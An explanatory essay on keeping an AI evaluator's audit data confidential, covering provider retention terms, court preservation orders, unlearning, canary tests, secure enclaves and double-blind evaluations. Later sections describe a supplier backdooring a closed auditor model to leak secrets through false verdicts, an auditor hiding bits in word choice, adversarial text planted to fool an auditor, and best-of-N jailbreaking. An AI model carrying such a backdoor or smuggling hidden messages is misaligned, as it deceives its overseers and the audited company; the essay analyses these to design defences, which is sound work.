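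An evaluator that stores less data leaves less to trace. RAND's *Memory Management, Delete When Able, Encrypt or Purge Stored Prompts and Results* recommends disabling, encrypting or purging an AI system's stored memory when it is no longer needed. An operator could do this at the end of each day's testing instead of waiting for the final report.

### Keeping enough evidence

An evaluation organisation that deleted everything couldn't defend its work. If A disputes the severity of the error-log fault in June, the transcripts are the best evidence of what happened. If someone later uses A's model to help attack a hospital, investigators will want records showing whether the evaluator missed the fault or A ignored the warning. The organisation also needs a history of who opened which files, since the Chinese Wall rule depends on it.

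One solution is for A to hold the archive. The evaluator packs the transcripts, prompts and verdicts into a file, gives it to A, and keeps only a cryptographic hash, a short string that software computes from the file. Changing a single character of the file changes the hash, and nobody can feasibly work backwards from the hash to the contents. In a dispute, A produces the file and both sides check that it matches. (If the organisation hashes short records separately, it should add a long random number to each. Otherwise someone could guess a record's text and use the hash to confirm the guess.)

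This leaves A holding the evidence of its own failings, and A might discard the file if it becomes embarrassing. The contract could provide that the evaluator's findings stand if A can't produce a matching archive. That would settle a dispute between A and the evaluator, but it wouldn't help an investigator who needs to read the transcripts.

A sealed archive is better for serious findings. An outside custodian stores an encrypted copy. A, the evaluation organisation and the custodian each hold one of three shares of the key, and any two shares can open the archive. The evaluator can't consult A's transcripts during B's audit, and A can't block an investigation that the other two support. After an agreed period, perhaps two years, all three destroy their shares. Until then, training on the archive would require two parties to break the agreement.

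### When a rival runs the underlying model

Suppose the evaluator runs on developer B's model. Each time it audits A, it sends its context to B's servers, including A's system prompt, the error-log prompts and the replies to them. A's secrets therefore reach B's computers even if B has never hired the evaluator. A probably has no contract with B, so A has to rely on the terms that the evaluation organisation accepted.

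The table compares the business terms of three main providers in late 2026. The terms come from OpenAI's guide to data sent through its API, Anthropic's *API and data retention*, and two Google Cloud documents about Google's model platform, *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform and zero data retention* and *Google models not designated as "Google Frontier Models" or "Advanced AI"*. Zero data retention means the provider doesn't store prompts or outputs after answering, except in stated cases.

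| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google Cloud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on customers' data | Only if the customer opts in | Only with express permission | Only with permission or on instruction |
| Retention of prompts and answers | Up to 30 days in logs for detecting abuse | 30 days for its most capable models, Fable and Mythos | Suspicious prompts for up to 90 days; everything for up to 30 days with certain Anthropic and OpenAI models |
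| Zero data retention | With approval, for some features | With approval, for some features, and generally not for Fable or Mythos | The customer must avoid or switch off several features; some models may not allow it |
| Safety exception | May withdraw it for particular models and customers, with written notice | May keep flagged sessions for up to two years | Staff may review flagged prompts from customers on standard terms |

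All three providers rule out training without permission, which deals with the slowest and least traceable leak. But an employee who reads a flagged conversation can learn about A's weakness, and a promise not to train doesn't cover what that employee remembers.

The safety exceptions matter more to an evaluator than to most customers, because its prompts resemble the misuse that providers look for. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives best-of-N jailbreaking, in which someone rewords the same request hundreds of times until a version gets past the safeguards, as a reason for keeping data. An AI evaluator does much the same to A's model, and drafts every variation on the provider's servers. The provider is therefore most likely to flag the sessions in which the evaluator found something dangerous. If Anthropic flags a session, it can keep the data for two years instead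 of for 30 days or not at all.

By default, Anthropic's staff can't read retained conversations. A small group of approved reviewers may do so when automated systems flag something, and every access goes into a log that the reviewers can't alter. These restrictions make casual snooping unlikely. Eligible customers can also get logs of access to their data, but the customer here is the evaluation organisation, so A should ask it to request the logs and pass them on.

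#### What zero data retention leaves out

An evaluator can have a zero-retention agreement and still store A's material with the provider. OpenAI's service for running evaluations keeps data until the customer deletes it and isn't eligible for zero retention. The same is true of uploaded files, saved conversations and vector stores. Anthropic keeps batch jobs for 29 days and the transcripts of its managed agents until the customer deletes them. Anthropic doesn't block zero-retention customers from using these features, so an engineer who moves A's tests to batch processing to save money could end the protection without noticing. On Google's platform, one interface stores conversations unless the software explicitly turns storage off.

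Caches are a smaller problem. OpenAI and Google may keep the results of processing a prompt for up to 24 hours, and Google may write them to disk in encrypted form when memory runs short. Google says it never serves one project's cache to another, so A and B need separate projects. Anthropic keeps the results of its safety classifiers even under zero retention. These results contain much less than a transcript, though many of them in a short period might reveal that an evaluation was under way.

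Buying a model through a cloud company can add another competitor to those handling the data. Google Cloud sells Anthropic's models while Google develops its own. According to Anthropic, prompts sent to its most capable models there, and the models' answers, stay in Google's cloud. Google says that customers who want Fable 5 or Mythos 5 must let it share this data with Anthropic for abuse monitoring. Using one of these models through Google Cloud to audit OpenAI could therefore put OpenAI's secrets within reach of both Google and Anthropic.

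#### Keeping the data with the customer

In June 2026, Anthropic began requiring 30 days of retention for its strongest models, because some misuse becomes visible only across many requests. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) contrasted this with OpenAI's plan, announced on 19 August, to monitor its most advanced models without retaining business customers' data. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) explains that the content stays on infrastructure the customer controls. Automated systems look for patterns across related interactions, and OpenAI receives only a limited signal about the type of risk. OpenAI was also developing a version that stores the content on its own servers, encrypted with keys that only the customer holds.

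Anthropic followed on 1 September with *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, which describes a system in which customers can keep the monitoring data in their own cloud accounts, under their own encryption keys. Alerts go to the customer's staff, and no Anthropic employee has to review anything. Until the system is ready, some customers can use the Fable models with zero retention. But *Covered Models* limits that offer to customers' own internal business applications, with possible extensions for certain products. An organisation that audits other companies for a fee should ask whether its work qualifies.

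These systems would keep A's transcripts away from a competing provider, which is a considerable improvement. But they also create another copy for the deletion clause to cover, because the "customer" is the evaluation organisation and the monitoring data goes into its cloud account. A could ask for a separate account for its engagement, with a key that A controls.

The evaluation organisation can avoid outside providers by running a model with public weights on its own machines, but a weaker model may miss faults that a stronger one would find. Running the evaluator on A's own model would keep the data at A, but A's model would be grading itself. If neither option is acceptable, the evaluation organisation should tell A which company's model it uses before A shares anything.

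### The order to preserve OpenAI's logs

A court can override a provider's deletion schedule. The New York Times sued OpenAI over copyright in December 2023, and on 13 May 2025 the court ordered OpenAI to start preserving logs that might be relevant. Willison's *OpenAI slams court order to save all ChatGPT logs, including deleted chats* notes that the order also covered paying API customers' outputs, which OpenAI had previously kept for 30 days.

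According to *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (Lightcap, 2025), the order required OpenAI to keep the data of API customers without a zero-retention agreement, even if they deleted it. The order did not affect customers with such an agreement, because OpenAI had never stored their prompts and answers. It also excluded ChatGPT Enterprise and ChatGPT Edu.

The US District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025) ended OpenAI's duty to keep new data as of 26 September 2025. OpenAI still had to keep the data it had already set aside, except for requests from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. It also had to keep preserving the logs of accounts linked to website domains that the news organisations had named.

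If an American evaluation organisation had audited A through the ordinary API in June 2025, it could truthfully have told A in July that the provider's normal policy was to delete logs after 30 days, but the logs would still have existed in October. Neither A nor the evaluator could have had them erased. Lightcap said that only a small legal and security team could open the preserved data, so a competitor's engineers couldn't have browsed it.

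Courts later made OpenAI disclose some logs as well as keep them. OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit* says that the company lost an appeal and gave the plaintiffs access to 20 million ChatGPT conversations, after removing or masking private details and restricting copying. In March 2026, Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* reported an order to produce 88 million more output logs. This de-identification protects people's names far better than it would protect an evaluator's secrets, because a transcript with every name masked could still show that error-log prompts work.

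Zero retention therefore protects A better than a promise of prompt deletion, because a preservation order can't recover what the provider never stored. The evaluation organisation does keep an archive, and destroying it on schedule might be unlawful if a lawsuit makes it relevant. The deletion clause needs an exception for legal holds and a requirement that the organisation tell A about them where the law allows.

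### Removing A from a trained model

If the evaluator has been trained on A's audit log, deleting the log does not remove what the evaluator learned from it. Unlearning means altering a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never been trained on certain data. The simplest method reverses the training step, moving the weights θ to θ + η∇ℓ(θ) instead of θ − η∇ℓ(θ), where ℓ is the loss on A's examples and η is the learning rate. This lowers the probability the model assigns to those examples. Further training on other material is meant to preserve the model's general ability.

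It is hard to know when to stop unlearning. In the earlier example, training on A's successful attacks raised the evaluator's use of error-log prompts from 5% to 61%, so unlearning should bring it back to 5%. If it falls to zero, B gets a worse audit, and anyone who notices that these prompts are missing may guess what the operator removed. But the operator knows the right figure only if it has a version of the evaluator that never trained on A's log, and it could then use that version instead.

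Researchers can make this comparison because they train the reference model themselves. For *TOFU* (2024), Maini and colleagues trained models on invented facts about 200 fictitious authors, then tried to make them unlearn some of those authors. They compared the results with models that had never seen the authors to be unlearned, and found none of the methods they tried effective. Asking a model about the deleted facts is a weaker test, because the model can learn to avoid giving an answer that its weights still contain.

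Removed knowledge can also return. In *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) tested unlearning methods designed to preserve a model's usefulness. The models kept an average of 21% of the knowledge they were supposed to forget, and 83% after quantization, which rounds the weights to save memory. These methods change the weights so little that rounding can erase many of the changes. An operator might quantize its evaluator to cut costs and accidentally restore its knowledge of A's weakness.

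Further training can have a similar effect. In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, Deeb and Roger (2024) retrained models on some of the facts they had unlearned. On the unlearned facts left out of the retraining, the models recovered 88% of their accuracy from before unlearning. Both studies are two years old, and newer methods may be more robust. Even so, an operator that relies on unlearning should repeat its tests after quantization and after each new round of training, since an evaluator that passed at the time of deletion may later fail.

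#### Starting again from a clean checkpoint

The more reliable remedy is to discard the trained model and go back to a checkpoint saved before the training on A's log. This takes little work if A's log was the last addition. If the operator trained on A's log in March, developer C's in April and developer D's in May, it has to return to the February checkpoint and repeat the training on C's and D's logs.

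Repeating that training can reintroduce what the evaluator learned about A's weakness. The evaluator that audited C in April had already trained on A's log, so error-log prompts probably make up most of the successes in C's log. A clean checkpoint trained to imitate those successes learns to favor error-log prompts without seeing A's data. To remove A's influence, the operator also has to exclude C's and D's logs or have a clean evaluator repeat those audits.

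Training separately for each client limits leakage and makes deletion easier. *Machine Unlearning* (Bourtoule et al., 2021) proposed dividing the training data into parts, training a separate model on each, and combining their answers. Deleting a record then requires retraining only the model trained on it. An operator could similarly train a small set of LoRA weights for each client, use them only in that client's engagements, and delete them when those engagements end. A would benefit from an evaluator that had learned from its earlier audits, and the copy used for B would never load A's weights. The operator would lose the chance to use A's data to improve its evaluator for everyone, but A's no-training guarantee is meant to prevent that use anyway.

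### Checking a promise not to train

A can't observe what the operator does with its log, but A can test the finished evaluator for signs that it was trained on the log, or examine how the operator trained it.

#### Canaries and membership tests

A can plant canaries in its documents to test whether the evaluator's model was trained on A's log. For example, A invents 1,000 project names of the same form and plants one chosen at random. After the next update, A measures the probability the model assigns to each name. If the model never trained on A's log, the planted name has only a 1 in 1,000 chance of ranking first, so a first place would be strong evidence that it did.

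The random draw gives the test a known error rate. Membership tests on ordinary records, which estimate whether a given text was in a model's training set, usually lack one. They typically check whether the model predicts the text better than expected, but a model may predict A's system prompt well because the prompt resembles public ones. *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* (Zhang, Das and colleagues, 2024) argues that it's impossible to establish how often such tests would flag a developer that hadn't trained on the text, and that randomly chosen canaries are a sounder basis for proof.

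Membership tests also often fail to detect data that a model was trained on. In *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (2024), Duan, Suri and colleagues found that several such tests barely beat random guessing on most pretraining data. Fine-tuning on a small audit log should be easier to detect, because the model may see each example several times, but the detection rate will depend on how the operator trained the model.

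Suppose a test detects training on A's log 20% of the time and gives a false alarm 1% of the time. Before the test, A thinks there is a 5% chance that the operator broke its promise.

| Result | Operator trained on the log | Operator did not | A's estimate afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test finds a sign of A's data | 0.05 × 0.20 = 0.010 | 0.95 × 0.01 = 0.0095 | 51% |
| Test finds nothing | 0.05 × 0.80 = 0.040 | 0.95 × 0.99 = 0.9405 | 4.1% |

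A positive result is a good reason to demand an inspection, though the operator is still almost as likely to be innocent as guilty. A negative result barely changes A's view. It would reassure A more if the test were more sensitive, but A doesn't know how sensitive the test is on this evaluator unless the operator trains a copy of the evaluator on similar data and lets A test the copy.

A canary test that finds nothing has the same weakness. The planted name may have appeared too rarely for the model to learn it. An operator might, perhaps in good faith, remove client names before training, which would delete the canary but keep the error-log prompts. Reinforcement learning might never train the model to write the name. To run the ranking test, A also needs the model's probabilities, which a hosted service may not provide. A search that finds no trace of A's text therefore can't rule out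 a habit that the evaluator learned from A.

#### Signed records and inspection

The operator can offer better evidence by documenting its training as it happens. For each stage, it records hashes of the data, the code, and the starting and final weights. It then signs the record and lodges it with an outside body so that the record can't be changed later. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) developed methods of this kind in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*. An inspector can rerun a stage from the recorded starting weights and data and check whether the result matches the record.

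Rerunning all of the training would take about as much computation as the original, so the inspector reruns a sample. If the operator secretly used A's log in 10 of 1,000 stages, a random check of 50 stages has about a 40% chance of including at least one of the 10. Small differences between computers also prevent a rerun from matching the original exactly, so the inspector has to allow a margin of error, and an operator might hide the use of a little of A's data within it.

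A perfect record can still hide the use of A's log. The operator could train a second, undisclosed model on the log, have it write practice scenarios, and truthfully record those scenarios as the main evaluator's training data. The inspector therefore has to check where the data came from as well as whether the calculation matches. A also needs to know that the model in the record is the one running in its competitors' audits, which sealed hardware can help establish.

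Inspectors may not get the access they need. In July 2026, news organisations asked the court to sanction OpenAI in the copyright case. *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI* (O'Brien and Noveck, 2026) reports that a lawyer for several of the newspapers alleged that the company had spent two years misrepresenting its ability to search its training data and logs for their work. Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight* reports that the motion also accused OpenAI of deleting conversation logs. There appears to be no public ruling on these allegations. The plaintiffs had court-ordered disclosure and sworn testimony, and the Times alone had spent more than $28 million on litigation against AI companies. An evaluator's client with a one-line right to "audit compliance" would have much less power to obtain evidence.

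A should therefore settle before the engagement starts which systems an inspector may search, what tools the inspector may use, and who will demonstrate that the search works. The inspector can plant a harmless test file and see whether the operator's search finds it. Since the inspection will reveal other clients' data, the inspector should tell A only whether the operator kept its promise.

The most practical check may be to monitor access to A's records. If the operator encrypts them from the first day and an outside custodian controls the key, the custodian can record every time a program uses it. The training system should never appear in that record. An engineer could still copy decrypted text during the audit, so the custodian's record can't prove that nobody trained on it, but there would be far fewer ways to do so undetected.

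## Sealed hardware and double-blind evaluation

Developer A can check most of the promises it receives only after handing over its material, if at all. A secure enclave lets A check some of them beforehand. An enclave, also called a trusted execution environment, is a hardware-protected part of a processor. The machine's operator cannot read its contents, and outsiders can verify which software it is running.

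Evaluators also want this protection. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025) point out in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* that an evaluator who tests a model through its developer's API shows the developer every question, and may be unable to verify a promise of zero data retention. The makers of ARC-AGI, a reasoning benchmark, therefore tested OpenAI's o3 model on a "semi-private" set of questions and held back their fully private set.

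### How A can check what an enclave is running

Suppose the evaluation organisation runs A's audit in an enclave on a rented cloud machine. Under the procedure described in *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026), the audit would go roughly as follows.

1. The machine starts the enclave. As each layer of software loads, the layer below it computes a cryptographic hash of the new layer, called a measurement, which any change to the code would alter.
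2. The enclave creates a new pair of encryption keys and puts the public key in a report with the measurements. The processor signs the report with a private key, which it derives from secret numbers that the manufacturer built into the chip.
3. A checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificates. It also checks that the report contains a random number that A has just supplied, so that nobody can reuse an old report. It then compares the measurements with those it expects.
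4. If everything matches, A sends its model weights or documents, or the key to them, over a connection that only this enclave can decrypt. The evaluation organisation makes the same checks before sending its test prompts.
5. The audit runs. The processor encrypts everything the enclave keeps in memory, so the cloud company's staff would see only scrambled data.
6. The software sends out the results that both sides agreed on and nothing else. The enclave shuts down, and the processor destroys the memory key, which makes any leftover data unreadable.

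A knows which measurements to expect because it can build the software from public source code and compute the hashes itself. This works only if the same source always produces exactly the same program. Otherwise A can tell that the software hasn't changed, but not what it does. Nobody outside the manufacturer can rebuild the chip's own firmware, so A has to trust Intel or AMD for that layer. The firmware is the same for every customer, though, so an operator can't install a special version to spy on A.

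Someone still has to read the code, because an enclave doesn't stop the program inside it from disclosing all the data it handles. *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* (Gloria Z, 2026) gives the example of an AI assistant that runs in an enclave but sends its prompts to Claude through an API. Anthropic receives the user's data even though the hardware worked as designed. To keep A's documents from the model provider, the evaluator has to run its model inside the enclave too.

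Reviewing each other's code is difficult when both sides want to keep theirs secret. A's software for running its model may reveal how the model works, and the evaluation organisation may not want to show how it grades answers. Trask and colleagues let each side hide parts of its code if a program confirms that those parts call only functions from an approved list. None of those functions can send data out of the enclave, so the other side can approve code that it can't fully read.

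Enclaves could also help enforce no-training guarantees. *Attestable Audit* (2026) describes a server with public code that loads secret weights, computes their hash and includes it in the signed evidence. If an operator ran its evaluator this way during developer B's audit, an inspector could compare the hash with the operator's training records and confirm that the audit used a version never trained on A's log.

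### The Gemini pilot

In a double-blind evaluation, the evaluator cannot see the model's weights and the developer cannot see the test prompts. On 27 August 2026, Isaac, Messing and Lum announced in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* that Google DeepMind had taken part in the first such test of a proprietary "frontier class" model. The model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, was the cheapest in its series and already a year old. The evaluators were organisations staffed by people.

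AVERI, a nonprofit research institute led by Miles Brundage, tested the model first. It used prompts that no model had ever processed, drawn from AILuminate, a safety benchmark run by the consortium MLCommons. The prompts covered hazards such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. Singapore's AI Safety Institute then tested the model with its own private prompts, meant to elicit content harmful in Singapore's context.

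PySyft, software from the nonprofit OpenMined, collected each side's code and material and ran nothing until both sides had approved it. The enclave ran on Google Cloud, with an Intel processor and one Nvidia H100 chip. AVERI's staff encrypted the prompts beforehand, then decrypted and graded Gemini's answers. Nobody published a safety score. According to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), AVERI gave Google a confidential report with qualitative findings and a few numbers, and took no payment.

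The table shows what Google and AVERI could see under the design. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* confirms that Google could see neither the prompts nor the responses.

| | Google | AVERI |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini's weights | Yes | No |
| Code that runs Gemini | Yes | Some of it |
| Test prompts | No | Yes |
| Gemini's answers | No | Yes |
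| AVERI's findings | What AVERI put in its report | Yes |

Trask and colleagues put the slowdown at under 5%, based on Nvidia's earlier measurements rather than the pilot. They give no price. Whoever launches the enclave pays for it, and the only privilege this gives them is being able to switch it off. The pilot mainly required people's time, for legal agreements and code review.

A small trial in 2024 had already pointed to this problem. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes how OpenMined worked with Anthropic and the UK's AI Safety Institute, using public stand-ins for their secrets. GPT-2 replaced Anthropic's model, and five rows of a biology dataset replaced the institute's test. The whole process took 28 minutes with everyone on one call, including 71 seconds to transfer the material, run the test and return the results. The researcher could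 see the model's full architecture, which a developer would normally want to hide.

#### What the evaluators still had to trust Google for

An enclave normally protects a customer from the cloud company, on the assumption that the cloud company and the chip manufacturer won't work together against the customer. In the pilot, the cloud company was also the developer that wasn't supposed to see the prompts.

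Trask and colleagues acknowledge several gaps. Google's own services signed and verified the attestation report. Outsiders could read the source code of the enclave's operating system but couldn't reproduce the exact builds, because that required Google's private signing keys. Rewriting Gemini's software to use only public components would have taken too much work, so the enclave ran some proprietary code that nobody at AVERI had inspected and no program had checked against the approved list. AVERI knew about this code and accepted it.

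Isaac and colleagues' statement that "Google cannot see the evaluator's test prompts" is therefore a little too strong. The evaluators had much better protection than an ordinary API would have given them, but that protection depended partly on Google. Half of the technical report's 30 authors also list Google as an affiliation, though the report openly discusses these weaknesses. Moving the enclave to another company's cloud would have made the evaluators less reliant on Google, but Google would have had to let its weights leave its own infrastructure.

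#### What double-blind testing would change for A and B

If B were audited this way, it couldn't record the prompts, so it wouldn't notice that the evaluator had added error-log prompts since February. The evaluator could also use the same hidden questions for every client, because no client would see them.

But AVERI's staff read all of Gemini's answers. A human or AI evaluator in that position still learns A's weaknesses and can take that knowledge to B. B's report also has to include the prompts that broke B's model, and those prompts may reveal what the sealed test hid.

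Secrecy about an evaluator's methods can also make a test worse. Bucknall and colleagues quote Anthropic's remark, after an early audit by the organisation that became METR, that it could have helped the auditors find more if it had known more about their approach. Bucknall and colleagues think giving evaluators greater access could make up for much of this lost help, though some work would be duplicated.

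### An AI evaluator sealed in with the records

Unlike a person, an AI evaluator can run inside the enclave that holds A's records. A 2026 proposal called the "auditor in a box" does this with an open-weight model. The developer and the auditor write and sign a plan that specifies which records go in, which prompts and programs run on them, and what may come out. Under the protocol in *Enabling Verifiably-Scoped Monitoring through Large Language Models and Trusted Compute*, the enclave's software never evaluates a question outside the plan, and any change in scope needs new signatures from both sides.

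An auditor might ask whether developer A trains its models on the models' written reasoning, and receive only a weekly yes or no. If the answer is wrong, A can correct the record that caused the error or propose a second question to clarify the answer. Every failed challenge goes into a public log, which should deter A from trying small changes until one passes.

A could also try to trick the model. The weights are public, so A can practise on its own copy until it finds a sentence that produces a clean verdict, then hide that sentence in its records. The plan can make this harder by listing several models, one of which is chosen at random when the audit runs. The existing prototype runs in a real enclave, but it is a demonstration in which anyone can sign in as both parties, and nobody has seriously tried to break it.

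Rowstron (2026), in *Agentic Witnessing*, built a similar system in which an outsider questions the sealed auditor. Here, the evaluation organisation would ask the questions, the auditor would search A's files, and a fixed filter would let out only "true", "false", "unsure" or "error". The auditor keeps no memory between sessions. Its full reasoning also leaves the enclave, but encrypted so that only the files' owner can read it.

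Under that arrangement, A would get everything it needs to repair the error-log weakness, while the evaluation organisation would learn only that A had failed a test, so it would have little information to pass to B. But the organisation's staff couldn't read the transcripts, so they would have trouble catching the auditor's mistakes.

Rowstron tested the system on the published code of 21 computer science papers, with questions such as whether the code implemented the system the paper described. It could tell the right code from the wrong code, but finding an unknown weakness in a new model is much harder. In the prototype, the owner of the files chose an outside model, such as Gemini or GPT, for the auditor to consult. If A chose such a model, its files would go to one of its competitors.

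#### A limited-purpose version of zero data retention

The auditor in a box could also let a model provider look for misuse across many conversations without its staff reading them.

Under the proposal, the provider encrypts each conversation with a key that only the enclave can use, so it stores text it can't read. To search for signs of weapons development, for example, the provider sends its question and the stored conversations into the enclave. Software in the enclave checks the question against the plan that both sides signed. If the plan allows the question, the provider receives only the agreed type of answer.

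This arrangement would help if the evaluator audited A with a model that B supplies. B could check for misuse, but it couldn't ask which prompts worked against A's model. The checks would need to allow for false alarms triggered by the evaluator's attack prompts. Unlike true zero retention, the arrangement would also leave B holding encrypted copies of A's secrets, so a flaw in the enclave could expose months of them at once.

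### How much an answer can reveal

If a run can return only one of m answers, it reveals at most log₂(m) bits on average, however much the model inside has read. With k runs there are mᵏ possible sequences of answers, so the limit is k × log₂(m) bits. Twenty yes-or-no verdicts can therefore carry up to 20 bits, enough to single out one item among 2²⁰, or about a million.

Someone could exploit this by numbering a million possible secrets, asking whether A's is in the first half of the list, then repeating the question on the half that contains it. Rowstron defends against this by limiting the number of questions. His auditor can give only four answers, so each answer reveals at most two bits and 40 questions reveal at most 80. The limit has to apply to all sessions combined, because even at one bit a question, seven sessions of 40 questions would be enough to extract a 256-bit encryption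 key.

The limit applies to the average, so a single answer can exceed it. If B initially thinks there is a 10% chance that A's model has the error-log weakness, a reliable "yes" from the enclave gives B log₂(1/0.10), or 3.3 bits. A "no" would give B only 0.15 bits, so the average is 0.47 bits.

The limit depends heavily on the form of the output.

| What leaves the enclave | Most it can reveal, on average |
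|---|---|
| One yes-or-no verdict | 1 bit |
| One of four grades for each of ten hazards | 20 bits |
| Pass or fail on each of 300 tests | 300 bits |
| A 500-word report in letters and spaces | About 14,000 bits |

The figure for the report counts every possible string of 3,000 characters, at log₂(27) bits per character, but most of those strings are gibberish. Readable English carries perhaps one bit per character, which still gives the report about 3,000 bits. Naming one of 1,000 kinds of attack takes only 10 bits, so even a 50-word report would have plenty of room to identify A's weakness.

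Somebody therefore has to read a free-text report before it leaves, and even a careful reader could miss a hidden message. The model can hide 20 bits in a harmless-looking report by choosing between "severe" and "serious" in 20 places. It would be safer to send only the grades to the evaluation organisation and the full text to A alone.

### Hidden messages from a closed model

A closed model may be a better evaluator than an open-weight one, and A would find it harder to practise on. But A has to worry about what the model's supplier trained it to do.

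Suppose B supplies the closed model that audits A, and B can see the verdicts. B could train the model to report a false violation whenever it finds that A uses a particular training method. A would challenge the verdict and win, but B would already know that A uses the method. The attestation would look normal, because the enclave would be running the exact model both sides had approved.

Each verdict reveals only about one bit of information. That is a fairly small loss if A is worried about its source code, but four yes-or-no verdicts are enough to identify the month of a launch.

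Using several models from different suppliers is a better defence. If five companies in five countries each supply a model and only the majority verdict leaves the enclave, three of them would have to collude to control the verdict reliably. A single dishonest model would still decide the verdict whenever the other four split evenly. If those four are each right 90% of the time and make mistakes independently, they would split in about 5% of cases, and more often on hard questions. B wouldn't know which verdicts its model had decided, so it could only get information out slowly and unreliably.

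### What still gets out

The findings are supposed to leave the enclave, so separate copies of the evaluator and separate staff are still necessary.

#### Timing, size and memory use

Some information leaks outside the output. Gloria Z notes that an operator can see the pattern of an enclave's memory reads and writes, even though the contents are encrypted. Tinfoil (2026), a company that sells enclave services, says even the size of a model's weights can be highly sensitive.

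The time an answer takes can also leak information. If an observer can distinguish 16 different response times, each answer may carry four extra bits that the limit on verdicts doesn't cover. Rowstron suggests making every answer take the same time, perhaps 20 minutes, but he didn't implement this. At that rate, an audit of 40 questions would take more than 13 hours.

The largest models will probably be harder to protect because they run across many chips. The 2024 trial's organisers warned that the timing of messages between chips could reveal proprietary information. The Gemini pilot avoided this problem because the model fitted on one chip. Trask and colleagues name larger clusters as the next step.

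#### Flaws in the hardware

In late 2025, researchers from Purdue University and Georgia Tech published an attack called TEE.fail. Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, explains that the attacker fits a small device between a memory chip and its slot and takes control of the operating system kernel. The attack takes three minutes and works on the latest enclaves from all three major chipmakers. According to SecurityWeek, it can extract the keys that sign attestation reports. An attacker with one of these keys could run A's audit on an unprotected machine and still pass all of A's checks.

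The attack affects Intel's and Nvidia's protections, which the Gemini pilot relied on. It requires physical access to the machine, which rules out most hackers but not the company that owns the data centre. Nothing suggests that Google carried out such an attack. Still, A would be wise to insist on a data centre that no competitor owns, and to ask who can open the machines.

*Attestable Audits* (2025) points out that the measurements identify the enclave's firmware and base software, so clients can refuse any version with a known flaw. They have much less protection against a flaw that nobody has reported. Gloria Z considers this the biggest problem with enclaves, because customers have no good way to audit the hardware.

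#### Investigations that nobody can plan in advance

Enclaves work best for questions that people can write down beforehand. MINT Research reports that when METR and Redwood Research investigated the Hugging Face break-in at OpenAI, their staff used about 1,300 transcripts to reconstruct the AI agents' message board. They could hardly have written and approved a program for that before reading any of the transcripts. In an enclave, each new line of inquiry would have needed another plan and another round of signatures.

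The auditor-in-a-box proposal is a compromise in which people first work inside the company to find out which questions matter, then turn some of them into sealed checks that return one bit a week. They come back periodically to look for new questions and make sure the checks still draw on the company's real systems. These visits matter because a sealed check covers only the records it receives. If A does its questionable training on a different cluster, the weekly answer will still be "no".
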